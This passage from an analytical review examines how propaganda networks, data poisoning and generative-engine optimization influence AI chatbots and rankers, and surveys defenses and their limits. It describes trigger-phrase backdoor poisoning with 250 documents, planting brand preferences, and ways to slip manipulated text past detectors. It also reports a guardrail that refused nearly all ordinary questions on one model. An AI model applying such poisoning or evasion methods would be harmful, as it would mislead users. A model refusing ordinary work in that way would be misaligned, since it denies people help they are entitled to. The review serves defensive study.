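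Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, which are topics that reliable sources barely cover. This fits what happens with other questions that have few sources, but it doesn't rule out manipulation, because a propagandist who invents an event also creates a topic that no reliable source has covered. The researchers respond that the network copies pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately and doesn't seem to target such gaps. That is a good argument about the network's intent, but a site that publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps without aiming at them.

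### The 2026 audits

Three newer audits tested different sets of claims. In April 2026, NewsGuard tested Claude on recent pro-Kremlin claims (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem*, 2026). In July, the British think tank Demos published an analysis of 3,000 answers about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian front group under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media ignore (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026).

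| Audit | Systems | Questions | Answers that repeated or supported a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 chatbots | Neutral, leading and malicious | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 chatbots | Broad and narrow | 5% |
| Marchl and colleagues, April 2026 | Claude | Neutral and leading | 15% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 5 models | One front group's claims | About 17% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5, Mistral Large | Topics without mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% |

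GDI looked for the questions most likely to cause trouble, and it counted answers that repeated a claim even if they attributed it or warned about it, so this table is not evidence of a trend. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all the answers.

Marchl and colleagues describe a sharp increase in Claude's use of Russian state-affiliated sources, from 4% in earlier audits to 15%. The 15% is three answers out of 20, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 38%. The network itself has grown, to nearly 300 active sites and 6.3 million articles in 2025. The audits don't show how often ordinary users see these claims, because nobody outside the AI companies knows how often people ask such questions.

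### Retrieved or trained in

A chatbot that repeats a Pravda claim may have just found it in a web search or may have learned it in training. A search engine can drop a page within hours, but removing something a model has learned may require retraining the model.

If a chatbot links to a Pravda article or repeats a claim too recent for its model to have learned, that is evidence of retrieval. In NewsGuard's 2025 audit, published on March 6, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated February 20 about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Trump. The chatbot's model almost certainly hadn't trained on that article. Claude's false answers in 2026 also concerned claims from the previous four months, and it cited web pages for them.

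In NewsGuard's wider audits, which aren't limited to Russian claims, the average rate at which chatbots repeated false claims rose from 18% to 35% in the year to August 2025. Mezha, a Ukrainian technology site, reports that NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi linked the rise to chatbots searching the web where they had previously declined to answer. The rate was still above 28% in January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

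An answer without a link is harder to trace, because the chatbot may have searched and not cited the page. Turning search off would rule that out, though a model can still agree with a leading question about something it has never read. GDI tried blocking 191 known sites from Claude's searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for one with it. Claude agreed with the claims about as often either way (10 and 13 of the 34 answers). It might have learned the claims in training, but it could also have found them on sites that weren't on the list.

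The audits are therefore decent evidence that Pravda articles reach chatbots through search, but almost none that models have absorbed them in training. Alyukov and colleagues can't rule out absorption either, because they looked for it mainly by counting citations.

### State media that models have learned

Much better evidence of influence through training data comes from China. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared CulturaX, an open training set, with news that the Chinese government had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, shared long passages with that news. This was 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had been copied onto other sites.

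They then tested whether commercial models had learned this material by giving them the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from it. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. Exact completions are much better evidence that a model was trained on the material than a chatbot's opinion would be.

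To see whether scripted articles change a model's answers, researchers trained Llama 2, an open model that had seen little Chinese, on 6,400 of them, then gave it ordinary instruction training in English. When asked in Chinese about China's politics, the retrained model gave a more favorable answer than the original almost 80% of the time. Training on the same number of other state-controlled articles on similar topics had less effect, so the scripted text itself seems to matter.

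Commercial models also answer questions about China more favorably in Chinese than in English. In a blind comparison, human raters judged the Chinese answer more favorable 75.3% of the time. Other Chinese writing could explain part of the difference, and Waight and colleagues believe any influence so far has been unintentional. The Chinese government controls much of what people write in Chinese, an advantage the Pravda network doesn't have in English.

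### What 250 documents can do

An October 2025 experiment suggested that data poisoning takes surprisingly little effort. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They added documents to the training data in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish whenever it saw the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

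The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data. An attacker may therefore need a roughly fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the data, in which case larger training sets offer less protection than researchers had assumed.

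A drill maker can't conclude that 250 articles would make a model prefer its drill. The trigger phrase appeared nowhere else in the training data, so nothing contradicted the planted documents. A well-known drill brand appears in thousands of reviews and forum threads, many of which recommend something else. Producing gibberish is also a simple behavior to learn, and the model does it only when someone types the trigger, whereas the drill maker needs to influence answers to ordinary questions.

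The researchers also measured the effect before post-training, which turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, further training on clean text weakened a planted behavior. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested a more complex behavior through post-training. The behavior appeared on at most 1.4% of prompts when planted text made up 0.01% or less of the data.

### Can anyone plant a brand preference?

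Graf and colleagues tested this directly in 2026. They planted short passages claiming, for example, that Citroën makes better cars than Renault, then checked whether the model found a sentence favoring Citroën more likely than the same sentence with the names swapped. They did the same for Boeing against Airbus and Pfizer against Moderna. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the preference, averaged over the three pairs:

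| Model size | Share of planted text | Raw model | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million parameters | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The preference appeared in the raw models but mostly faded after instruction training, especially in the larger one. In that model, planted text making up 0.001% of the training data left a shift of only 2.3 points after instruction training, which could be chance. That share is about 520,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), slightly more than the roughly 420,000 in the 250 gibberish documents. When the passages read like ordinary text, without question-and-answer labels, the effect on the largest model disappeared even at the highest share.

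It is unclear why the Chinese articles had a more lasting effect on Llama 2. One likely reason is that the model was trained on them just before instruction tuning, while the brand claims were scattered throughout its earlier training data. Llama 2 had also learned little Chinese, so there was less to outweigh the new material.

Commercial models are far larger than 1.3 billion parameters and get more extensive post-training, so a planted preference between famous brands may fade even more in them. The experiment didn't test brands that almost nobody else has written about. If the only account of the drill maker's "TorqueLock" clutch in the training data were the company's own, the model would have nothing else to draw on, and instruction training might not change that.

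## What happens to rankings when everyone optimizes

Most experiments on AI answers change one page and leave competing pages unchanged. On the real web, competing sellers respond, and a tactic that helps one seller may no longer help once the others copy it. The ranking can also become less useful to buyers.

### Two sellers and one recommendation

Suppose makers A and B sell equally good drills, and an engine recommends one of the two in each answer. The recommendations bring in $1,000 of profit a month in total, and optimizing a page costs $200 a month. If only one maker optimizes, it gets 80% of the recommendations. If both do or neither does, each gets half.

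| | B doesn't optimize | B optimizes |
|---|---|---|
| A doesn't optimize | A $500, B $500 | A $200, B $600 |
| A optimizes | A $600, B $200 | A $300, B $300 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns $100 more by optimizing, whatever the other does, so both optimize. They split the same sales as before, but each spends $200 on optimization and earns $300 instead of $500.

Optimizing brings a maker $300 of extra sales profit in either column, so neither maker would optimize if it cost more than that. Language models have made rewriting much cheaper, so more markets probably face the dilemma.

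The makers face the same choice every month, so they could in principle hold back. Martinez cites a 2025 model in which Hu treats attacks on rankings as an endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma and looks for conditions under which sellers cooperate. Suppose each maker holds back until the other optimizes, and then optimizes forever. With the figures above, a maker who breaks the truce gains $100 in the first month and loses $200 in every later month. Holding back pays off if the maker values a dollar of profit next month at more than a third of a dollar this month. That threshold is low, but each maker must also be able to tell when the other has optimized, and a truce among ten makers is much more fragile than one between two.

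Experiments with several optimizers mostly fit the table. Nestaas and colleagues found the same dilemma with hidden instructions, and Puerto and colleagues found that the gains from rewriting shrank as more sellers adopted it. In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 questions with five pages each and rewrote zero to four of a page's rivals. With no rewriting, the page supplied 20.0% of the answer. When only its rivals could be rewritten, its share averaged 18.0% across those five levels of competition.

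Rewriting the page with any one of 15 methods did better than that on average, at 18.7% to 22.0%, so everyone had a reason to optimize. But once all four rivals had changed, pages rewritten with a single method fell below the original 20.0%, leaving them worse off than if nobody had optimized.

The five shares always add up to 100%, so equally good optimizers would all return to about 20%. The single-method pages probably fell lower because some rivals used stronger methods, which is a reason to keep looking for stronger ones. The researchers' own system, which reads the rival pages and picks a combination of methods, performed best. Its share started at 32.6% and fell by only about a tenth under full competition. However, an AI judge scored its pages 4.9 for faithfulness to the original source, compared with 8.3 for pages that weren't rewritten. The lower score is a warning sign but doesn't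 prove deception, because the score doesn't distinguish accurate additions from invented ones.

### Rules that anticipate gaming

The payoff table takes the ranking rule as given, but an engine can choose its rule with the sellers' response in mind. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this as a game between a Jury and a Contestant:

1. The Jury publishes a rule f that gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection.
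2. The Contestant, whose features are x, sees the rule and can change them to y at a cost c(x, y).
3. The Contestant chooses the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y). Acceptance instead of rejection is worth 2, so a rejected Contestant will change if it can reach acceptance for less than 2.

The Jury succeeds if its verdict matches what the Contestant deserved before making any changes.

In their example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. If the school selects pupils by the number of books at home, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. To use invented numbers, suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 200 books, a place is worth $1,000 to the parents, and a book costs $10. Parents are then willing to buy up to 100 books. With a cutoff of 200, children from every home that already had at least 100 books can get in. If the school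 raises the cutoff to 300, only homes that already had at least 200 can reach it, so the school selects the children it wanted.

Families with 200 to 299 books qualified from the start, but the higher cutoff means they must now buy more. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) treats this extra effort as a burden in its own right. An honest author who has to polish an abstract just to keep up with other authors is in the same position.

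Raising the cutoff also works only if the school knows roughly what books cost and the price is similar for everyone. If books were free, every family could reach any cutoff, and the school would learn nothing from the number of books. AI evaluators face nearly the same problem with some features of text, because anyone can use a language model to add headings, figures or a more confident tone with almost no effort.

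It therefore makes sense to rely more on features that are expensive to change. Hardt and colleagues tried this on 7,076 short posts from Apontador, a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. They assumed that a spammer would lose money by removing a link or phone number but could easily change the number of words. Their classifier used these assumptions and beat a standard one even when spammers changed little and the assumptions were partly wrong. But the researchers computed the spammers' responses, and real spammers may make changes the researchers didn't anticipate.

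Keeping the rule secret helps less than it seems to, because outsiders can infer the rule from its decisions, as optimizers such as AutoGEO do.

### Better products or only better scores

In Hardt and colleagues' model, the Jury judges people by their original features, so any change counts as gaming. But if a drill maker responds to a ranking by building a better drill, the ranking has been useful. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a rule can encourage this kind of response.

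The difficulty is that an evaluator sees only results that several kinds of effort can produce. A student can raise a test score by studying or by cheating. A restaurant can get better reviews by cooking better food or by paying for them. Suppose an engine ranks drills by reviews and sales, and a maker has $1,000 to spend:

| Use of the $1,000 | Points for reviews | Points for sales |
|---|---|---|
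| Improve the drill | 3 | 3 |
| Buy fake reviews | 5 | 0 |
| Buy its own drills | 0 | 5 |

If the engine ranks only by reviews, faking reviews earns 5 points and improving the drill earns 3. If it averages the two measures, improving the drill still earns 3 points but each trick earns 2.5, so the honest choice wins even though the engine can't detect either trick.

If the tricks become cheaper and each earns 7 points, a trick is worth 3.5 points under equal weights, and the maker cheats. Changing the weights doesn't help, because giving less weight to reviews makes it more attractive for the maker to buy its own drills. The maker can also split the money between the tricks and gain 3.5 points on both measures, which is more than the better drill gains on either.

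Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if a maker can do better on the measures by moving money from improvement to tricks, no rule that rewards higher scores on them will make it choose improvement. If it can't, a simple weighted sum of the measures is enough to make it choose improvement. So an engine whose measures have become too easy to fake needs a new measure, because a more elaborate formula for the old ones won't help.

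Time can make improvement more attractive, because a better drill keeps earning good reviews while a trick may need repeating. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) models people whom an evaluator assesses again and again. If a unit of improvement costs c⁺ and a unit of gaming costs c⁻, nobody chooses improvement when

(1 − βγ) × c⁺ > c⁻

The factor β is how much people care about the future, and γ is how much of an improvement lasts. Both lie between 0 and 1. If both are 0.9, a suitable rule can encourage improvement even when improving takes up to about five times as much effort as gaming. In a one-time assessment, a suitable rule can do so only if improving takes no more effort than gaming.

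People just below a cutoff may be the hardest to steer toward improvement. In the model from *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), they prefer manipulation that takes little effort but might fail to improvement that takes more effort but is certain to work. A page that ranks eleventh when the engine reads ten is in this position, and so is a paper slightly below the acceptance line.

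### Copying the current winner

Real publishers don't know the ranking rule, so they look at which page came first and try to work out why. Oren Kurland and Moshe Tennenholtz of the Technion in Israel call this setting competitive search, and their group has studied it as a game in which publishers revise their pages after each ranking.

The main finding is that publishers copy the top-ranked content. *Driving the Herd* (2021) explains that this is reasonable because past rankings are essentially the only information publishers have about the hidden ranking rule. It also points out that an engine could influence what publishers write through what it ranks first.

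*CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) compares a contest among students with one among language models. In the student contest, four people competed on each of 15 search queries for seven rounds. The models competed on 30 queries for 30 rounds. In both contests, the winning pages grew more alike over time, and so did the top two pages in each ranking.

The models copied more than the students, but only slightly at first. After seven rounds, the students averaged 3.8 different documents out of four, and the models averaged 3.6 or 3.75, depending on the prompt. The choice of model mattered more. In longer contests with five players, Google's Gemma 2 ended with about 2.5 different documents out of five, so about half the pages were duplicates. All the players in a model contest ran on the same small model with different assigned personas, which probably made their pages more alike than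 those of real competitors.

As the models copied winning pages, human raters saw no clear trend in relevance and at most a slight decline in quality. When the researchers told the models not to copy, the pages became more varied, but their quality and relevance were lower in most rounds. A page usually wins for some good reason, and pages that copy it pick up some of its strengths.

The greater loss may be variety. If ten drill pages repeat the top-ranked page's points about torque, a buyer who cares about noise finds nothing about it. Ranking pages by their probability of being relevant is the standard approach for a fixed collection, but Mordo and colleagues cite earlier work by Ben Basat and others showing that it is no longer the best one when authors change their pages in response.

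*A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2025) also reports that a model's edits raised a page's rank more when the ranker ran on the same model. Publishers therefore have a reason to use the engine's model as well as copy the winning page. Job applicants similarly gain by using the same model as the employer.

### Do the adjustments settle down?

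If publishers keep revising their pages in response to each other, they may reach a Nash equilibrium, where no publisher can gain by changing only its own page. Rankings would then be predictable and publishers could stop rewriting, but the pages wouldn't necessarily be good.

*Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* (Dekel, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when publishers all optimize for an answer engine. It treats each document as a point on a map, where similar texts lie close together. The engine forms its answer by averaging the documents nearest to the question, sometimes mixing in its own knowledge, and credits documents close to the answer. Publishers want credit, but the model penalizes them for moving away from their original text.

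The outcome depends on how the engine divides credit among documents. In simulations with five publishers, they almost never stopped revising when the document closest to the answer got all the credit. For example, two drill makers could keep moving their pages closer to the answer to beat each other, until one decides that the credit isn't worth distorting its text and goes back to the original. The other can then move back toward its own original, which gives the first a reason to try again.

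If credit instead falls linearly with distance, the publishers are guaranteed to settle when the engine uses every document in its answer, but there is no such guarantee when it uses only a few. A smoother, exponential rule has no guarantee either, although the publishers settled in every simulation where the engine used all the documents.

Commercial engines read only a small selection of the web, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. They also turn one question into several searches, and *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) shows that there may be no equilibrium when publishers compete on several queries at once.

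Settling isn't always better for users. In most of Dekel and colleagues' simulations, giving all the credit to the closest document produced more relevant answers and citations than the rules that encourage settling, but publishers did worse. The exception was an engine with no knowledge of its own, whose answers became less relevant under that rule. Relevance in this model means closeness on the map. A false page about drills can be as close to the question as a true one, so the model doesn't measure accuracy.

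### Twenty rounds of chasing an AI ranker

The simulation in Gao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, deals more directly with quality. It repeats four steps:

1. **Rank.** Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks the five to ten pages available for each question. It does this five times in shuffled order, and the researchers average the results.
2. **Discriminate.** A statistical model compares the top 10% of pages with the rest on 25 features, such as length, headings, citations and similarity to the question. It picks the five most telling features, and the winners' average values become the target.
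3. **Rewrite.** Each losing page has about a 29% chance of a rewrite, in which GPT-5.4-mini moves it toward the target. The instructions are to preserve the facts and invent nothing.
4. **Evaluate.** At the start and after every fifth round, Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the pages from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and usefulness.

The researchers ran 20 rounds on 20 questions in each of six domains, and repeated everything five times. They mainly measured the correlation between a page's closeness to the winning features and its judged quality. A correlation of 1 means pages fall in the same order on both, and 0 means no relationship.

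| Domain | Correlation at start | Correlation after 20 rounds | Quality at start | Quality after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

The correlation fell in all six domains, by 0.068 on average, but stayed positive. The winners also became easier to identify from the 25 features alone. The features therefore became better predictors of a page's rank and worse predictors of its quality, as Goodhart's law predicts.

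The correlation started weak, averaging 0.12, and ended at 0.05. About four-fifths of the fall came in the first five rounds. After that the correlation fluctuated, and in News it was above its starting value at round 15.

Judged quality changed little. The paper describes it as nearly unchanged in several domains and higher in Retail, which is fair for News and Debate but omits a 0.18-point drop in Books. The paper also doesn't discuss a larger change in Web, where the AI answers written from the pages covered 14.6 percentage points fewer of the aspects a complete answer should include, although the quality of the pages barely changed. This drop in coverage deserves a follow-up because users read the answers.

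The pages also didn't become much more alike, even though the H in CHASE stands for homogenization. This result probably differs from the contests in *CSP* because the rewriting model was given a few numerical targets to match and not the winning page itself.

### How far to trust the decline

Gao and colleagues ran two controls. In one, they left the pages alone and kept ranking them. The pages' similarity to each other stayed the same, as it had to, but the paper doesn't report the correlation with quality for this control. The other is more useful. It kept the rewriting but chose the targets at random, to check whether repeated rewriting was enough to cause the decline:

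| Domain | Change with ranking-based targets | Change with random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

This supports the explanation that optimizing for the ranker caused most of the damage. But Debate is weak evidence because its correlation in the random-target runs started at only 0.009 and had little room to fall. The control also covered just three domains, with three repeats each.

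The measure is also noisy. In an extra Debate run that changed only how the researchers chose which pages to rewrite, the correlation started at 0.050 instead of 0.104, before any page had changed. That difference is nearly as large as the decline in the main Debate run. The correlation fell in all six domains, which is more convincing than the decline in any one of them. If the correlation in each domain were equally likely to rise or fall, it would fall in all six about 1.6% of the time.

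### Engines that change their rankers

CHASE keeps the same ranker for all 20 rounds, whereas live engines replace their models and adjust their search systems. A new ranker may reward different features, which publishers then have to learn.

It is uncertain how much changing the ranker reduces an optimizer's advantage. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on one ranker's preferences and entered it in contests against four untrained models. It won 60% of rounds, while the best rival won 11%. On three rankers it hadn't trained on, its share fell to between 27% and 29%, not far above the 20% expected by chance. But a second version, trained on a different ranker, won 44% to 58% of rounds on rankers it hadn't seen. A change of ranker can therefore remove most of an optimizer's advantage or little of it, depending on how much the old and new rankers have in common.

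If optimized pages slowly return after each change, as they did after Google's updates, the link between ranking and quality would repeatedly weaken and partly recover. CHASE can't show how fast this would happen, because its rounds don't correspond to any number of days.

CHASE differs from the live web in other ways that could make its results too pessimistic or too optimistic. Its publishers get a much clearer signal than real ones, who see ChatGPT consider different pages each time they ask the same question. That probably makes the simulation too pessimistic. But its publishers were also mostly honest. An audit of 3,472 rewrites found invented content in only 3.4%, and no publisher bought reviews or published new pages. The simulation also omits the search step, where a rewritten page can drop out before the model reads it.

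CHASE is therefore decent evidence that an unchanging AI ranker gets worse at rewarding quality when publishers optimize for it, but weak evidence of how much this has happened on any live engine. An engine's operator could measure this by having people rate a sample of pages before and after each update, then checking whether the higher-rated pages still have more of the features its ranker rewards.

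## Technical defenses and the evidence for them

An answer engine can resist manipulation when it searches, when it chooses which pages to read and when it writes the answer. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval-augmented generation, adds a fourth stage, tracing a bad answer back to the text that caused it. An AI evaluator usually has no search step and reads one document, so fewer of these defenses apply. Defenses tested on fixed attacks often fail against attackers who adapt, and nearly all the tests below used fixed attacks.

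### What the search step blocks

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether classic search spam reaches AI answers in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*. They ran 11,800 search terms through Google, looked for spam in the top 50 results, and built a set of 1,000 spam pages, each paired with the term that returned it. The set covered link farms, keyword stuffing, redirects, cloaking (showing search engines a different page from the one visitors see) and promotions mixed into copied legitimate text. They then entered each term three times in each of nine answer engines and recorded at what point the spam page dropped out.

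| Stage | What counted as a block | Share blocked, of spam reaching that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the question | The engine didn't search | 15.7% |
| Retrieval | The spam page wasn't in the results | 98.2% |
| Writing the answer | The engine retrieved the page but didn't cite it | 85.2% |

Together the stages stopped 99.78% of the spam, and ChatGPT cited none of it. The most successful spam mixed promotion into legitimate text, and 17% of those pages got into the search results on Komo, a small answer engine.

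The 98.2% probably overstates how well the engines recognize spam, because a page counted as blocked whenever it failed to appear. Chen and Koudas found that answer engines' searches rarely return the pages Google returns, whether honest or spam. A comparison group of honest pages from the same Google results would show how much of the 98.2% is due to filtering, and one of the study's own checks suggests that much of it is not. When the researchers entered the engines' reworded searches into Google itself, 98.16% of them no longer brought up the spam page, because the spammers had targeted different words and not because Google had become better at spotting spam.

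This still protects users from spammers who target one exact phrase, but it offers less protection against a drill maker who works out how engines phrase their searches and writes content to match.

The same study offers much weaker evidence that text aimed at the model gets through where old spam fails, though later papers cite it for that claim. The researchers built 450 small websites, 50 for each of seven new techniques and two baselines, and told the engines to search only those sites, so the pages never had to compete with the rest of the web. The results also give each technique's share of the successes, not how often it succeeded. An equal share among the nine would be 11%. On Perplexity, pages with shorter paragraphs made up 28% of those retrieved, and pages stuffed with predicted searches made up 20%. These two techniques worked better than the others, but the results don't show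 how well they would do on the open web. Liu and colleagues' posts on public sites are better evidence that new text can get through.

Other researchers have found the engines less safe. In *Unsafe LLM-Based Search*, Luo, Peng and colleagues observed AI search engines quoting malicious content and citing malicious sites. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) reports that this audit found malicious content in nearly half of cases even for harmless keyword searches. Chen and colleagues' result can also be right, because they followed particular spam pages, and another bad page can replace one that drops out.

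ChatGPT's share of links to high-ranking sites was nearly 50% higher than Google's. This preference for well-known sites keeps out link farms, but it also keeps out honest newcomers and doesn't protect against a comment planted on a reputable site, a risk that Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

### Whether the methods that work are easy to detect

Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, measured how well manipulation works and how easily a platform could spot it. (Aggarwal and colleagues' question set has the same name but is unrelated.) They applied 15 methods to 729 items, mostly products, and had a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, rank each list before and after the edit, in ten random orders. The gain is

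(rank before − rank after) ÷ (number of items − 1)

A gain of 100% means the item moved from last place to first. In a list of ten, a gain of 18% is about 1.6 places.

They tried three detectors. The first looks for promotional words such as "best". The second measures perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text looks to a language model. The third asks a language model whether the description contains anything meant to influence a ranking system. They set the third detector to flag 6% of the original descriptions, the same share as the first. To test the detectors, they replaced every flagged description with its original and measured the remaining gain.

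| Method | Gain, no filter | Flagged by AI detector | Gain left, AI detector | Gain left, word list | Gain left, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled text tuned on the ranking model | 3.1% | 100% | 0% | −0.5% | 0% |
| Trial and error, Llama as writer | 17.9% | 60% | 7.4% | 9.8% | 5.4% |
| Trial and error, Qwen as writer | 17.7% | 22% | 13.6% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Rewrite combining several styles | 12.5% | 31% | 10.8% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
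| Added quotations | 10.5% | 76% | 2.0% | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| Added statistics | 9.0% | 74% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 2.2% |
| Authoritative tone | 8.3% | 10% | 7.8% | 4.7% | 4.3% |

Measuring perplexity revealed only the tuned, garbled text, which had little effect. The other methods in the table made descriptions more predictable than the originals, so a perplexity filter would not catch them.

The AI detector scored a random description from the Llama version of trial and error higher than a random original 95% of the time, which is excellent by a common measure. But a platform has to pick one cutoff, and at the cutoff used here the detector missed 40% of those manipulated descriptions. It also missed more than 90% of the combined and authoritative rewrites that moved a product into first place.

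Switching the writing model from Llama to Qwen cut the share of content the detector flagged from 60% to 22% and barely changed the gain. Nobody was trying to evade the detector, so an attacker who tried would probably have even less flagged.

Using both filters leaves much less of the gain but flags 10% of the originals. The cutoff also doesn't carry over well to new products. When the researchers set it to flag 5% of originals in four datasets, it flagged 43% in the fifth. A shop that tuned its filter on power tools and applied it to cosmetics might wrongly flag a large share of honest sellers.

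Results depend as much on the test setup as on the filter. The same set of garbled texts gained 25% under their developers' evaluation script and 5% under the shared one. A defense's success against an attack is therefore weak evidence unless the attack worked in that setup without the defense.

### A page detector and the base-rate problem

In *GEO-Flag*, Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to recognize optimized web pages. For each of 400 questions, they used a human-written page from before October 2022, an AI-polished copy of it, and an AI-written page with the same main facts. They then had eight kinds of optimizer, including human annotators, rewrite some of the human and AI pages.

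Existing detectors did fairly well overall, but partly because they detected AI writing rather than manipulation. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, caught every page that used the most explicit manipulation, but its false positive rate was 77 percentage points higher on honest AI-written pages than on honest human-written ones. Zero-shot language models tended to miss pages that people had optimized by hand. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught only 4% of those pages, compared with 99% of the explicit manipulation.

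Chu and colleagues therefore trained their model on pairs of pages. With s as the model's score for "optimized", the training minimizes

classification error + max(0, m − [s(optimized) − s(original)]) + |s(polished) − s(original)|

The second term is zero only if optimizing a page raises its score by at least the margin m. The third is zero only if ordinary AI polishing does not change the score. This raised the F1 score from 86% to 94%. The published results imply that the detector caught about 92% of optimized pages in the test and wrongly flagged about 4% of the rest. It wrongly flagged about 12% of honest AI-written pages, but under 1% of honest pages that people first wrote.

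Even a detector this good can be wrong about half the time when it raises an alarm. Suppose an engine checks 10,000 pages about drills, of which 5% are manipulative, with a detector that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of honest pages:

| | Pages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 500 | 450 |
| Honest | 9,500 | 475 |
| Total | 10,000 | 925 |

Of the 925 flagged pages, 475 (51%) are honest. To bring that share below 10%, the engine would need a false positive rate of about 0.5%. The problem doesn't show up in the benchmark, where 63% of the test pages were optimized and only about 3% of the flags were wrong.

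The base rate also makes it hard to measure how common optimization is. Chu and colleagues ran the detector on 10,095 pages that Google or Gemini had returned for 1,000 real searches, and it flagged 8.9%. If the 4% error rate holds on the live web, the true share is nearer 5%. If humans wrote nearly all the unoptimized pages, the true share is close to 9%, but if AI wrote most of them, false alarms could explain most of the flags. Among the pages with a usable date, fewer than a fifth of the total, the flagged share rose from 7.0% of those last modified in 2024 to 16.4% of those from 2026, but AI writing presumably spread over the same period.

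Chu and colleagues say the tool is for transparency and risk analysis, not automatic blocking, because optimization isn't inherently malicious. That seems right. A flag could be a reasonable basis for checking a page more closely, but not for removing it.

### Filtering pages before the model reads them

Zheng and colleagues tested filters against false claims in well-written pages. They took 247 questions with five sources each and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite one source per question in two ways. One version improved the structure and wording but kept the facts. The other added a false claim in at least three places, backed by invented experts or studies. Three open models answered the questions. An answer that asserted the false claim counted as a full success for the attacker, and one that hedged the claim or also gave the truth counted as half.

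| Defense | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7% |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 54.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 52.5% |
| C-GEO Guard (trained for this task) | 29.2% |

The two standard filters removed at most 3.2 percentage points. They flagged fewer than 1% of the passages because developers built them to catch content that breaks safety rules, and a fluent but false claim about a drill's torque doesn't break any.

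A third standard tool, from NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, checks whether the retrieved pages support the draft answer. It is poorly suited to this problem because a retrieved page does support the false answer. The tool lowered the attack success rate by about five percentage points on two of the models. On the third model, Llama 4 Scout, it refused 98.4% of ordinary questions.

C-GEO Guard, the researchers' own filter, removed 26.5 points. It compares each passage with the typical passage from each of eight kinds of manipulation and blocks close matches. It is small enough to run with little compute, and it barely changed the accuracy of answers to unattacked questions.

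The filter still blocked 2.2% of the passages when the rewritten page was truthful. Each question had about 11 passages, so if these errors were independent, roughly one question in five would lose at least one honest passage. Readers may not notice because the other sources fill the gap, but the publisher may lose a citation.

The 26.5-point reduction also depends on familiar attacks, because the filter was trained on examples from the same template. Against a template that GPT-5.5 wrote independently, the filter removed 16.2 points. This is still far better than the standard filters, and it is a fair estimate of how the filter would perform against new wording.

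A filter could in principle help an attacker by removing an honest passage that contradicts the attacker's false claim. Zheng and colleagues report that Granite Guardian did this with Llama 4, where 74 answers got worse and 57 got better. But the filter flagged only about 17 of roughly 2,780 passages (0.61%), so it can't have directly changed the sources for more than about 17 questions. Most of the 131 changes were probably random variation between runs. The risk is worth checking for, but this test doesn't show how common it is.

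### Reranking, and what counts as an attack

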